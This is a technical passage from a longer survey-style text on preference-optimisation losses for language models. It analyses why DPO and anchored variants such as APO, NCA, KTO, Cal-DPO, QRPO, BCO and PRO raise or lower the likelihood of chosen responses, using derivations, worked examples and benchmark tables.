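| Stronger Preferred | GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | a Llama answer | chosen low, rejected high |

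APO-zero, APO-down and DPO all widened the reward margin on every dataset. APO-zero consistently gave the highest rewards to both the chosen and the rejected responses, and APO-down the lowest. DPO's rewards were close to APO-zero's in the first steps of training, then fell to levels like APO-down's. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that this intermediate behaviour explains why DPO was not the best method on any dataset.

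The weights explain the early part of DPO's path. Before training, the weights in APO-zero and NCA are half those in DPO, so the first gradients of the three losses differ only in length. RMSProp, the optimiser in these experiments, divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so most of that difference cancels. APO-down starts differently because its first gradient acts only on the rejected responses.

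APO-zero and DPO behave differently later in training. Suppose the rejected response's reward has fallen to $r_l=-3$ and the chosen response's reward is still zero. APO-zero now pushes the chosen response up about five and a half times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down. Under DPO the two weights are still equal, and both have shrunk to 0.047. Unlike APO-down, DPO never pushes a chosen response down directly, so the fall in chosen rewards under DPO probably comes from the parameters that the two responses share.

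APO-zero also gave the highest rewards to the *rejected* responses, even though its loss pushes them down at every step. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that the loss can control the two rewards separately. The likely reason is again the shared parameters, since raising the probability of a chosen response can also raise that of a similar rejected one. APO-down's weights add to the gap between the two methods. In outcome B, it pushes the rejected response down with a weight of 0.045, compared with 0.007 for APO-zero. In these runs, the choice of loss moved the two rewards up or down together.

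D'Oosterlinck and colleagues plot the trajectories and discuss them by rank, but the ranking doesn't show whether the chosen responses became more likely. Final rewards of 1, −1 and −2 for APO-zero, DPO and APO-down would rank the same as −1, −2 and −3, but APO-zero would have raised the chosen likelihood only in the first case. The ranking was the same on all four datasets and on pairs that the model hadn't trained on, so it is good evidence that the anchor affects the level of the rewards, but weaker evidence that APO-zero prevents displacement. The plotted runs don't include paired KTO, so they can't test the claim about its chosen reward.

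The results on CLAIR also show that reward accuracy can differ from ranking accuracy. Training produced a positive average reward margin, but the rejected responses remained more probable on average than the chosen ones. Llama had written the rejected responses itself, so they started with much higher log probabilities, and training narrowed the gap without closing it.

The curves also did not predict the quality of the trained models. The trajectories on CLAIR and Stronger Preferred looked very similar, but the models' benchmark scores differed sharply. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to how the responses in each pair differ. A light revision differs from the original mostly in ways that improve it, whereas two answers from different models also differ in many irrelevant ways, and training can widen the margin through any of these differences.

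## Why the chosen likelihood can still fall under an anchored loss

NCA, KTO and APO-zero all push a chosen response's probability up once it has fallen, but none guarantees that it will rise, because the push on the rejected response acts on the same parameters. A short calculation gives the ratio between the two pushes at which the chosen response starts to gain probability.

### The change after one training step

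Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log probability, the direction in which a change of parameters raises it fastest, and let $g_l$ be the same for the rejected response. One step of size $\eta$ on a single pair moves the parameters by $\eta\beta\,(a\,g_w-b\,g_l)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the upward and downward weights. If the step is small, each log probability changes by the inner product of this movement with its own gradient:

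$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx\eta\beta\,\big(a\,\lVert g_w\rVert^2-b\,g_w\!\cdot g_l\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx\eta\beta\,\big(a\,g_w\!\cdot g_l-b\,\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

In the first line, $a\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ is the effect of pushing the chosen response up. The other term is the side effect of pushing the rejected response down, and it lowers the chosen response if the two gradients point in similar directions. The chosen response gains only if

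$$\frac ab>\frac{g_w\!\cdot g_l}{\lVert g_w\rVert^2}.$$

Under DPO, $a/b$ is always 1, so the chosen response's probability falls whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, no matter how far it has already fallen. At any given point in training, an anchored loss combines the same two gradients, so it can prevent this drop only by changing $a/b$.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive these equations and call the effect gradient entanglement. *Stable Preference Optimization* reaches the same condition for DPO. An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so $g_w\cdot g_l$ can exceed $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ only if the rejected response has the longer gradient. When it does, DPO lowers the likelihood of both responses, and the rejected one falls further. If the chosen response has the longer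 gradient, both likelihoods can rise. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues found that the rejected gradient is often the longer one, which fits the usual pattern of both likelihoods falling.

Much of the overlap comes from words that the two responses share. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-2 small with DPO to label the sentiment of tweets. In one dataset, the responses were single words, "Positive" or "Negative". In two others, both responses had the same ending after the label, as in "Positive sentiment based on my judgement". The chosen log probability rose with single-word responses but fell with both endings, and it fell further with the longer one. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposite directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost parallel.

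Their theory explains why the shared ending can lower the likelihood of the chosen response. Suppose the model predicts these words better after the right label than after the wrong one. A word that the model already predicts well has a small gradient, so the rejected response has the larger gradient at each of these positions. DPO then lowers the probability of the shared words in both responses, and if the ending is long enough, this decrease outweighs the gain in the right label's probability.

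The inequality describes how the two pushes interact, but it can't reliably predict the outcome of a whole run. In the experiment, the measured gradients for both endings satisfied the condition for the chosen response's likelihood to rise, but it fell anyway. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose.

### A worked example

The numbers that follow are an illustrative calculation, not a published result. Take a pair with $\lVert g_w\rVert^2=1$, $g_w\cdot g_l=1.2$ and $\lVert g_l\rVert^2=2$. The chosen response now gains only if $a/b$ exceeds 1.2. Assume that the gradients stay fixed and that the steps are small. In suitable units of training time, the implicit rewards then change at the rates

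$$\dot r_w=a-1.2\,b,\qquad \dot r_l=1.2\,a-2\,b.$$

DPO, NCA and APO-zero all start with $a=b$, as does KTO when $\lambda_D=\lambda_U$, so the chosen response at first loses probability under each of these losses. The table shows what happens next for three of them. KTO with its anchor at zero follows the same path as APO-zero.

| Loss | Lowest $r_w$ | $r_l$ at that point | $r_w$ and $r_l$ at a margin of 1 | $r_w$ and $r_l$ at a margin of 3 |
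|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none, keeps falling | – | −0.33 and −1.33 | −1.00 and −4.00 |
| APO-zero | −0.16 | −0.88 | −0.12 and −1.12 | 1.18 and −1.82 |
| NCA | −0.03 | −0.25 | 0.13 and −0.87 | 0.55 and −2.45 |

Under DPO, the chosen reward falls a quarter as much as the rejected one throughout training. When the margin reaches 3, the log-probability of the chosen response has fallen by 10 nats at $\beta=0.1$.

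Under APO-zero, the chosen likelihood starts rising again because the downward weight on the rejected response shrinks. When $r_l$ reaches −0.88, that weight has dropped from 0.250 to 0.207, while the upward weight on the chosen response is still 0.248, so the ratio of upward to downward weight is 1.2. The recovery starts sooner under NCA because its upward weight also grows as the chosen likelihood falls. At $\beta=0.1$, the dip is 1.6 nats under APO-zero and 0.3 under NCA, small enough to miss in a noisy training curve.

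A larger overlap would deepen the dip, but on a single pair with small steps, the chosen likelihood recovers early under the anchored losses. The differences between the anchors become serious only after a chosen response has lost much more probability for some other reason, such as updates on other pairs or a very large step. The next table gives the weights for such pairs.

| $r_w$ | $r_l$ | DPO, $a=b$ | NCA, $a$ | NCA, $b$ | APO-zero, $a$ | APO-zero, $b$ |
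|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| −2 | −4 | 0.119 | 0.821 | 0.009 | 0.105 | 0.018 |
| −6 | −8 | 0.119 | 0.996 | 0.0002 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 |
| −6 | −4 | 0.881 | 0.996 | 0.009 | 0.0025 | 0.018 |

When the chosen response has a reward of −6 and the rejected response has a reward of −8, APO-zero's upward weight is about seven times its downward weight, well above the required 1.2. The update still raises the chosen response's likelihood, but the upward weight is only a hundredth of its initial value. NCA's upward weight on the same response is close to its maximum of 1.

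In the last row, the chosen response has fallen further than the rejected one. APO-zero then pushes the rejected response down about seven times as strongly as it pushes the chosen one up. This ratio of upward to downward weight, 0.14, is worse than DPO's ratio of 1, so the chosen response keeps falling in the example. NCA avoids this imbalance when both rewards are negative, because its upward weight is then above 0.25 and its downward weight is below 0.25.

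Large steps can produce such positions directly. If $a=b$ at the start, a large enough first step carries the chosen response past the point where small steps would have turned it around. Under KTO or APO-zero, it may land where the push has almost vanished. This fits Ethayarajh and colleagues' warning that both rewards can decline if KTO's learning rate is too high.

### Raising the chosen response can narrow the margin

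In the example, the same equations show that the upward weight that helps $r_w$ recover also narrows the margin. Each unit of it raises $r_w$ by 1 but $r_l$ by 1.2, so the margin shrinks by 0.2. Each unit of downward weight lowers $r_w$ by 1.2 and $r_l$ by 2, which widens the margin by 0.8. All the growth in the margin therefore comes from pushing the rejected response down.

This holds for any pair on which DPO lowers the chosen response. Increasing the upward weight by $\varepsilon$ changes the growth of the margin in proportion to

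$$\varepsilon\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\!\cdot g_l\big),$$

which is negative exactly when DPO makes the chosen response less likely. The table shows the rates of change in the example when the rewards are −2 and −4.

| Loss | Change in $r_w$ | Change in $r_l$ | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.024 | −0.095 | +0.072 |
| APO-zero | +0.084 | +0.091 | −0.007 |
| NCA | +0.810 | +0.967 | −0.157 |

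The two anchored losses restore the likelihood of the chosen response here, but they raise that of the rejected response even more. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues observed something similar on held-out pairs, where APO-zero gave the highest rewards to both the chosen and the rejected responses.

Published analyses are consistent with this trade-off. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues note that a higher $a/b$ makes it easier for the chosen response's likelihood to rise and harder for the rejected one's to fall. If the gradients overlap and have similar lengths, usually either the chosen likelihood rises or the rejected one falls, but not both. Razin and colleagues prove that adding an SFT term, or giving the preferred response a larger weight, adds a non-negative multiple of $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ to the change in the preferred response's log probability, which favours a rise but doesn't guarantee one.

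Weakening the downward push on rejected responses instead has a similar side effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reduces this push when a rejected response is already very improbable. This shrinks the term $b\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ but leaves $a\,g_w\cdot g_l$ unchanged, so the rejected response can become more likely even though the loss is still pushing it down.

For overlapping gradients, the chosen response holds or gains probability while the rejected one holds or loses it only if

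$$\frac{g_w\!\cdot g_l}{\lVert g_w\rVert^2}\;\le\;\frac ab\;\le\;\frac{\lVert g_l\rVert^2}{g_w\!\cdot g_l}.$$

*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this range the disentanglement band, and in the example it runs from 1.2 to 1.67. Both responses lose probability below the band and gain it above. Both anchored losses enter the band after their initial dip and stay there. KTO with $\lambda_D=1.33$ and $\lambda_U=1$ would start inside the band. APO-up has an initial ratio of 2, so it would start above the band and raise the probability of both responses.

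The upper limit divided by the lower one equals $1/\cos^2\phi$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients. With a cosine of 0.85, as in the example, the upper limit is 39% higher than the lower one. With a cosine of 0.99, it is 2% higher. The more closely the gradients align, the narrower the range of weights that moves the two responses' likelihoods in opposite directions.

The band's position also varies from pair to pair and from step to step. A loss calculates its weights from the rewards alone, not the gradients, so the anchor can place $a/b$ in the band for some pairs and outside it for others. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues draw no general conclusion about KTO because its ratio depends on the constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$. The ratio also depends on the slope of the sigmoid at the two rewards, which Chen, Wu and colleagues include in their list of weights for different losses.

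### Testing the band

A more direct solution is to measure the gradients and set $a/b$ to $\lVert g_l\rVert/\lVert g_w\rVert$, which always lies inside the band. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues proposed this rule in 2024. Chen, Wu and colleagues developed it into a method called reward calibration, which rescales the two gradients during training. It can be added to most preference losses. To save time, they estimate the gradient lengths from the model's output layers and smooth the ratio over recent steps.

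The experiments used models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters, trained mainly on UltraFeedback. On Pythia-2.8B without calibration, DPO and IPO often lowered the likelihood of both responses, while CPO, a pairwise loss with an added likelihood term, could raise both. With calibration, training more often lowered the likelihood of the rejected response without lowering that of the chosen one, usually after a short transition. Changing only the balance between the push on the chosen response and the push on the rejected one altered the likelihoods as predicted, which is better evidence for the band than a correlation between different losses.

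None of the losses in these experiments was NCA, KTO or APO, but several scored each response separately. One of these, DIL-BCE, uses the loss $-\log\sigma(r_w)-\log\sigma(-r_l)$ with $\beta=1$. This is close to NCA, but it has no penalty on the chosen response and gives the rejected one full weight. DIL-BCE kept the ratio steadily near the centre of the band, and the probability of the chosen responses held steady while that of the rejected responses fell.

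A second pointwise loss, DDRO, gave worse results. Its upward weight is constant and its downward weight depends only on the rejected response. On Pythia-2.8B, it left the band and did not produce the desired pattern, so scoring the responses separately was not enough to produce it. On Mistral-7B, DDRO averaged 16.5 on six benchmarks, compared with 36.4 for DIL-BCE, and calibration raised DDRO's average to 36.3. On Qwen2.5-7B, DDRO worked normally and calibration made almost no difference.

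On Mistral, the uncalibrated DPO and DDRO models had identical low scores, to two decimals, on MMLU-Pro, BBH and ARC. Two models that had only got somewhat worse would be unlikely to match so closely, so this looks more like a breakdown in how both answered those tests. The recovery shows that calibration can prevent a failed run, but it gives little evidence about the benefit of a slightly higher chosen likelihood.

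### Interference from other pairs

A real update combines many pairs, and each of them can affect every chosen response. For pair $i$ in a batch, the first-order change is, apart from a constant factor,

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w^i\mid x^i)\propto\sum_j\Big(a_j\,g_w^i\!\cdot g_w^j-b_j\,g_w^i\!\cdot g_l^j\Big).$$

Only the terms with $j=i$ come from the pair itself. The remaining terms depend on how strongly the loss pushes the other responses in the batch and on how similar those responses are to $y_w^i$ inside the model.

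*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared one DPO step on a single pair with one step on a whole dataset. After the step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, although it was not in the training data. After the step on the whole dataset, many of the chosen responses became less likely.

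Kim and colleagues attribute this to correlations in meaning between responses. Their theorem for DPO treats each response as if it moved independently, in which case a chosen response becomes more likely whenever the model underestimates how often that response wins its comparisons. The theorem fits the result for a single pair but not the result for the dataset. Razin and colleagues produced displacement by training on one pair for up to 100 steps, so interference between pairs is an additional cause rather than a necessary one. No choice of $a/b$ for an individual pair can remove this interference.

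The fading weights of KTO and APO-zero also matter most here. Suppose a chosen response has a reward of −6 and the other pairs in the batch are still near zero. Under APO-zero, its upward weight is 0.0025, while every other push in the batch has a weight of about 0.25, so the other pairs will largely determine whether its likelihood rises or falls. Under NCA, its upward weight is 0.996, about four times the weight of each other push. This makes recovery more likely, but the combined effect of many smaller interfering terms can still be larger.

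### Rewards and scores on reasoning data

The best-known comparison of DPO, KTO and NCA on the same data is in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2024). The paper also introduced the Eurus models and UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset that NCA's developers also used to test their loss. Some of its researchers also worked on the NCA paper, so the comparison is an outside test of KTO but not a fully independent test of NCA.

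Each UltraInteract pair contains a correct and an incorrect attempt at a math, coding or logic problem. Some problems take several turns, in which the model receives feedback on a wrong attempt and tries again. Yuan, Cui and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral-7B and CodeLlama-70B on correct solutions and general conversations. They then trained for one epoch on 220,000 pairs from UltraInteract and 340,000 from UltraFeedback. All three losses used $\beta=0.1$ and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. For KTO, the ratio of $\lambda_D$ to $\lambda_U$ was 1.33.

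The reward curves for the 7B model match the weights. The rejected rewards fell and the margins grew under DPO, KTO and NCA. The chosen reward also fell under DPO, ending below zero, but it rose and stayed positive under KTO and NCA. In the 70B model, the DPO rewards fell towards minus infinity and the run failed.

The scores below are percentages, averaged within each group of tasks. The overall average covers all twelve benchmarks equally.

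| Tasks | 7B SFT | 7B DPO | 7B KTO | 7B NCA | 70B SFT | 70B KTO | 70B NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (3 benchmarks) | 44.9 | 37.0 | 44.5 | 43.4 | 61.0 | 57.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics (5) | 54.2 | 52.5 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 60.3 | 62.7 | 63.4 |
| Problems with several turns (2) | 21.9 | 26.5 | 31.4 | 30.0 | 36.0 | 44.4 | 38.9 |
| BBH (general reasoning) | 64.6 | 65.0 | 67.6 | 64.3 | 79.9 | 80.8 | 80.0 |
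| IFEval (following instructions) | 44.0 | 42.5 | 43.1 | 42.7 | 49.2 | 46.4 | 49.2 |
| Average of all 12 | 46.5 | 44.5 | 48.8 | 48.1 | 57.1 | 58.4 | 59.0 |

For the 7B model, most of DPO's disadvantage comes from coding, where its score fell by almost eight points. KTO and NCA largely avoided this drop but didn't improve coding either. Their largest gains were on multi-turn problems, where DPO also improved. Yuan, Cui and colleagues point out that fine-tuning had used only single-turn data from UltraInteract, so part of this improvement comes from new data rather than from the loss function.

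At the end of training, the chosen rewards of the 7B models ranked in the same order as their average scores, with KTO first, NCA second and DPO last. Yuan, Cui and colleagues therefore hypothesise that a higher chosen reward is especially useful in reasoning, where few possible answers are correct. In open conversation many answers can be good, so it may matter less which one gains probability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the DPO, KTO and NCA models all scored 7.38, up from 7.15 before preference training.

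The ranking is weak evidence, since it compares three runs and KTO and NCA differ by only 0.7 points. On the 70B model, NCA had a higher average score than KTO. The order of their rewards also follows partly from the losses, because NCA starts to push a chosen response down when its reward exceeds 0.69, while KTO keeps pushing it up. The contrast between DPO and the two anchored losses has stronger evidence and agrees with the NCA paper's experiments on other starting models.

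### Other measurements

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues compared a wider range of losses on TL;DR, using Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The log probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses tended to fall under DPO and R-DPO, a length-corrected variant. The chosen log probability rose under CPO, RRHF, SLiC-HF and DPOP, which all add a term for the chosen likelihood. Under SPPO, which scores each response separately, the chosen log probability also rose and the rejected one fell. Their discussion of the curves doesn't cover KTO, so we can't tell from it whether KTO's fading push would have been strong enough.

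A likelihood term can also keep the chosen response's probability from falling without raising it. DPOP adds its penalty to the DPO loss only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model, and the penalty pushes the probability back to the reference level. In a small artificial problem studied in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), the chosen probability stayed flat under DPOP, as this design would suggest. It fell to zero under plain DPO and rose when DPO had an unconditional likelihood term.

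Chosen rewards are also useful for monitoring DPO. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) evaluates 16 DPO configurations with different values of $\beta$, learning rates and numbers of steps, using models that act as agents and call software tools for tasks in areas such as retail and banking. A positive chosen reward was a better guide to which checkpoint to keep than the margin or the reward accuracy. One overfitted configuration scored 0.01 on the banking tasks. The result shows that a run can fail despite a healthy margin, but not that every fall in chosen likelihood is harmful.

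Vu and colleagues provide the clearest measurement so far of chosen responses losing probability under an anchored loss. When they trained the speech model GPT-SoVITS with NCA, the chosen recordings gained probability on average, but about a quarter of them did not. Average reward curves like those from Yuan, Cui and colleagues therefore cannot rule out displacement on individual pairs under KTO or NCA.

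## Losses with a regression target or a learned baseline

NCA has a finite target for the chosen response, an implicit reward of $\ln 2$, while KTO and APO-zero keep increasing that reward without limit. Cal-DPO and Quantile Reward Policy Optimization set an explicit target and penalise the squared distance from it, but their targets can differ by hundreds of nats.

### Cal-DPO

Write $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ for the two log-ratios, so that $r_w=\beta\rho_w$ and $r_l=\beta\rho_l$. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, add two squared errors to a DPO term without $\beta$:

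$$L_{\text{Cal-DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\rho_w-\rho_l)+\Big(\rho_w-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(\rho_l+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The squared errors pull the log-ratio towards $+1/(2\beta)$ for the chosen response and $-1/(2\beta)$ for the rejected one. As implicit rewards, these targets are $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$ for any $\beta$. They are based on a convention that assigns a true reward of $\tfrac12$ to every chosen response and $-\tfrac12$ to every rejected one. Xiao and colleagues call a log-ratio calibrated if it equals the true reward divided by $\beta$.

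This definition omits the term $\log Z(x)$ that appears in the exact solution of the RLHF problem. If half of the reference model's responses would count as chosen and half as rejected, the exact solution roughly doubles the probability of each chosen response, a gain of 0.69 nats. But at $\beta=0.001$, the value that Xiao and colleagues typically use, Cal-DPO's target is a gain of 500 nats. They state that Cal-DPO, DPO and RLHF share the same best policy given enough data and capacity. In general, this holds only if rewards are scaled so that $Z(x)=1$.

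A chosen response with a log probability of −250 under the reference model can never gain that much. In practice, the finite target then works as an endless push. The distance also weakens the anchor. Apart from the DPO term, which is negligible at this $\beta$, the ratio of the upward to the downward weight is

$$\frac ab=\frac{1-2r_w}{1+2r_l}.$$

The ratio is 1 before training, as in DPO. If the rejected response loses 50 nats and the chosen one does not change, the ratio rises only to 1.11. In the earlier worked example with overlapping gradients, the chosen response gains only if the ratio exceeds 1.2. Under Cal-DPO at $\beta=0.001$, the chosen response would lose about 11 nats before recovering.

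Xiao and colleagues plotted implicit rewards during training for Zephyr-7b-sft on UltraFeedback and for a model trained on TL;DR summaries. In both cases, the rejected rewards fell and the margins grew under both DPO and Cal-DPO, but the chosen rewards dropped below zero under DPO and kept rising under Cal-DPO. The paper gives these results only as curves, without figures for the size of the gain.

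On GSM8K, the Zephyr model scored 28.1% before preference training, 21.8% after DPO and 34.9% after Cal-DPO. Xiao and colleagues hypothesise that DPO scored poorly because the likelihood of chosen responses fell. But SLiC, which they define as a purely pairwise hinge loss, scored 33.7%, so a high score on this test doesn't require an anchor. Cal-DPO's lead was clearer on IFEval, which tests instruction following. It scored 21.7% there, and the next best loss scored 13.3%.

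### Quantile Reward Policy Optimization

The exact solution gives each response the implicit reward $R-\beta\log Z(x)$, so the natural regression loss is

$$L=\big(R-\beta\log Z(x)-r\big)^2.$$

The obstacle is $Z(x)$, the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers. It is hard to estimate because rare answers with very high rewards dominate it. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples for normally distributed rewards and $\beta=0.1$.

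Their method, QRPO, avoids the estimate by changing the reward. It replaces $R$ with the quantile $R_q$, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher than the response in question. If scores are continuous, the quantiles of the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like. The average is then a simple integral:

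$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{q/\beta}\,dq=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

For small $\beta$, $\beta\log Z$ is close to $1+\beta\log\beta$, which gives the loss

$$L_{\mathrm{QRPO}}=\big(R_q-1-\beta\log\beta-r\big)^2.$$

Each response has its own target, and no second response is necessary. At $\beta=0.1$ the targets are as follows.

| Quantile of the response | Target for $r$ | Target log-ratio | Change in probability |
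|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | +0.23 | +2.3 | multiplied by 10 |
| 0.90 | +0.13 | +1.3 | multiplied by 3.7 |
| 0.77 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.50 | −0.27 | −2.7 | divided by 15 |
| 0.10 | −0.67 | −6.7 | divided by about 800 |

When the goal is to maximise the quantile with a KL penalty, only responses that beat about 77% of the reference model's output should gain probability. If two answers are sampled from the reference model, both fall below this threshold 59% of the time, so even the better one should lose probability. At $\beta=0.01$ the threshold is about 95%, and both answers fall below it 91% of the time. Most chosen responses in such data should therefore become *less* likely, but NCA, KTO and APO-zero would raise their probability from its starting level regardless.

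QRPO can also raise the likelihood of both responses in a pair, which neither APO-zero nor APO-down is designed to do. At $\beta=0.1$, quantiles of 0.95 and 0.85 give targets of +0.18 and +0.08, while quantiles of 0.6 and 0.3 give −0.17 and −0.47. Whether a response's likelihood should rise or fall depends on its quality relative to the model's usual answers, so the developer doesn't have to choose one direction for a whole dataset.

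QRPO needs extra information, namely a numerical score for every response, from a reward model or software tests, and a set of scored answers from the reference model for every prompt. With ten reference answers, the estimated quantile moves in steps of 0.1, and each step shifts the target log-ratio by 1 nat at $\beta=0.1$ and by 10 nats at $\beta=0.01$. Matrenok and colleagues found that generating more reference answers improved performance. Quantiles also discard the size of the differences between scores, although the method allows further transformations that restore some of the shape of the score distribution.

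Matrenok and colleagues argue that fixed targets move probability towards high-scoring responses, whereas pairwise losses let it drift to responses outside the data. Their main results are reward-model scores and performance on AlpacaEval 2 and LeetCode, none of which measures the likelihood of the chosen responses. On LeetCode, a Llama model with eight billion parameters passed 20.9% of test cases on average before training with either method, 30.2% (±1.4 points) after DPO and 32.7% (±1.0 points) after QRPO.

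### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, use the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as KTO. They train a classifier to predict the label, with the implicit reward as its score. For one response of each kind, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{BCO}}=-\log\sigma(r_w-\delta)-\log\sigma(\delta-r_l).$$

The baseline $\delta$ is the midpoint between the average rewards of thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, and the method tracks it with a moving average.

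For any $\delta$, this loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss. To prove it, let $u=r_w-\delta$ and $v=\delta-r_l$, so that $u+v=r_w-r_l$. Then

$$(1+e^{-u})(1+e^{-v})=1+e^{-(u+v)}+e^{-u}+e^{-v}>1+e^{-(u+v)},$$

$$\text{and taking logarithms,}\quad -\log\sigma(u)-\log\sigma(v)>-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l).$$

A low classification loss therefore guarantees a low DPO loss, which helps explain why labeling each response separately can replace comparisons. It doesn't guarantee a higher likelihood for the chosen response, since a low DPO loss doesn't either.

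Jung and colleagues choose $\delta$ to make the bound tight. The surplus terms, $e^{-u}+e^{-v}$, are smallest when $\delta$ lies exactly halfway between $r_w$ and $r_l$. But for a single pair, this choice gives

$$L_{\mathrm{BCO}}=-2\log\sigma\Big(\frac{r_w-r_l}{2}\Big),$$

which is twice the DPO loss with half the $\beta$. The tightest baseline removes the absolute level altogether. In both outcome A, with rewards of 2 and −1, and outcome B, with rewards of −2 and −5, the loss is 0.40 and both weights are 0.18.

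With a baseline $\delta$ for the whole dataset, BCO has an upward weight of $a=\sigma(\delta-r_w)$ and a downward weight of $b=\sigma(r_l-\delta)$. Like the batch average that Jindal and colleagues used in KTO, $\delta$ follows any decline that all the responses share, so it can't stop one. But BCO does correct a pair that falls further than the rest. With $\delta=-3.5$ and rewards of −6 and −8, the upward weight is 0.92 and the downward weight is 0.01.

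BCO has a second component for data in which the two labels come from different kinds of prompt. For example, a model that writes well but codes badly gets thumbs-up on writing and thumbs-down on coding. BCO estimates the probability that a prompt belongs to the thumbs-up data, and multiplies the loss on a thumbs-down response by the corresponding odds. A coding prompt with a probability of 0.2 has odds of 0.2/0.8, so the loss on its thumbs-down response is multiplied by 0.25.

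Jung and colleagues tested the baseline on preference pairs from Anthropic's HH data and UltraFeedback, with StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B. The baseline, which moves with the rewards, gave a higher win rate than a fixed anchor of $\delta=0$ on both datasets and for both models. In a separate test with unbalanced prompts, StableLM's win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo was 12.2% with neither component, 13.8% with the baseline alone and 16.2% with both. Jung and colleagues plot the surplus terms during training but do not report the likelihoods of the chosen responses.

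### Splitting the DPO loss

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* calls the missing level likelihood underdetermination and traces it to one part of the DPO loss. Let $m=r_w-r_l$ be the margin of a pair. Because $\log\sigma(m)-\log\sigma(-m)=m$, the loss splits into

$$-\log\sigma(m)=-\tfrac12 r_w+\tfrac12 r_l+D(m),\qquad D(m)=-\tfrac12\log\sigma(m)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-m).$$

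The terms $-\tfrac12r_w+\tfrac12r_l$ act on each response separately, pushing the chosen one up and the rejected one down with a constant weight of one half. $D(m)$ stays the same if the two responses swap labels, and it is smallest at a margin of zero. It acts as a regulariser that holds the model near the reference, but it restrains only the difference between the two responses.

The same split works for a whole distribution $\mu$ of responses to a prompt. Let $s(y)$ be the probability that $y$ beats a random response from $\mu$, minus one half. Then the average DPO loss over all pairs is

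$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[s(y)\,r(y)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2}\big[D\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)\big].$$

Estimating the first term requires human preferences, but the regulariser uses no labels, so it can also cover responses that nobody has judged. Ordinary DPO applies the regulariser only to the labelled pair, so the likelihoods of both responses can rise or fall together without raising the loss. If the regulariser covers every possible response, the loss rises when the pair's likelihoods drift away from those of other responses.

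The paper assumes that an optimum exists and that the model can set each probability freely. It proves that, at the optimum, the probability of every unlabelled response is multiplied by the same factor $C$. The factor is larger than $C$ for responses with a positive score and smaller for those with a negative score. With one labelled pair, the chosen response therefore has the largest factor. Because probabilities must sum to one, that factor exceeds 1, so the chosen response becomes more likely. As with NCA's theorem, the assumption of free probabilities removes the interference that causes displacement.

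Nobody can sum over all responses, so the proposed method, PRO, lumps every unlabelled response into one "hyper response". Its probability is one minus that of the labelled responses. For long text, this is almost exactly 1 both before and after training, so its implicit reward is close to zero, and the experiments set it to zero. The full regulariser thus turns back into a zero anchor. With equal weight on each comparison, the loss for pairs, PRO-P, is

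$$L_{\text{PRO-P}}=-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)+D(r_w)+D(r_l),$$

and its weights are

$$a=\sigma(r_l-r_w)+\tfrac12-\sigma(r_w),\qquad b=\sigma(r_l-r_w)+\sigma(r_l)-\tfrac12.$$

Both reach zero at $r_w\approx0.76$ and $r_l\approx-0.76$, which at $\beta=0.1$ are 7.6 nats above and below the reference, respectively. The chosen target is close to NCA's, but PRO-P also sets a floor for the rejected response.

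| | $r_w$ | $r_l$ | DPO, $a=b$ | PRO-P, $a$ | PRO-P, $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Outcome A | 2 | −1 | 0.047 | −0.333 | −0.184 |
| Outcome B | −2 | −5 | 0.047 | 0.428 | −0.446 |

In outcome B, the downward weight is negative, so PRO-P also raises the likelihood of the rejected response. If the two gradients overlap, this helps the chosen response recover. The weights are still equal at the first step, so the chosen response's likelihood may dip initially.

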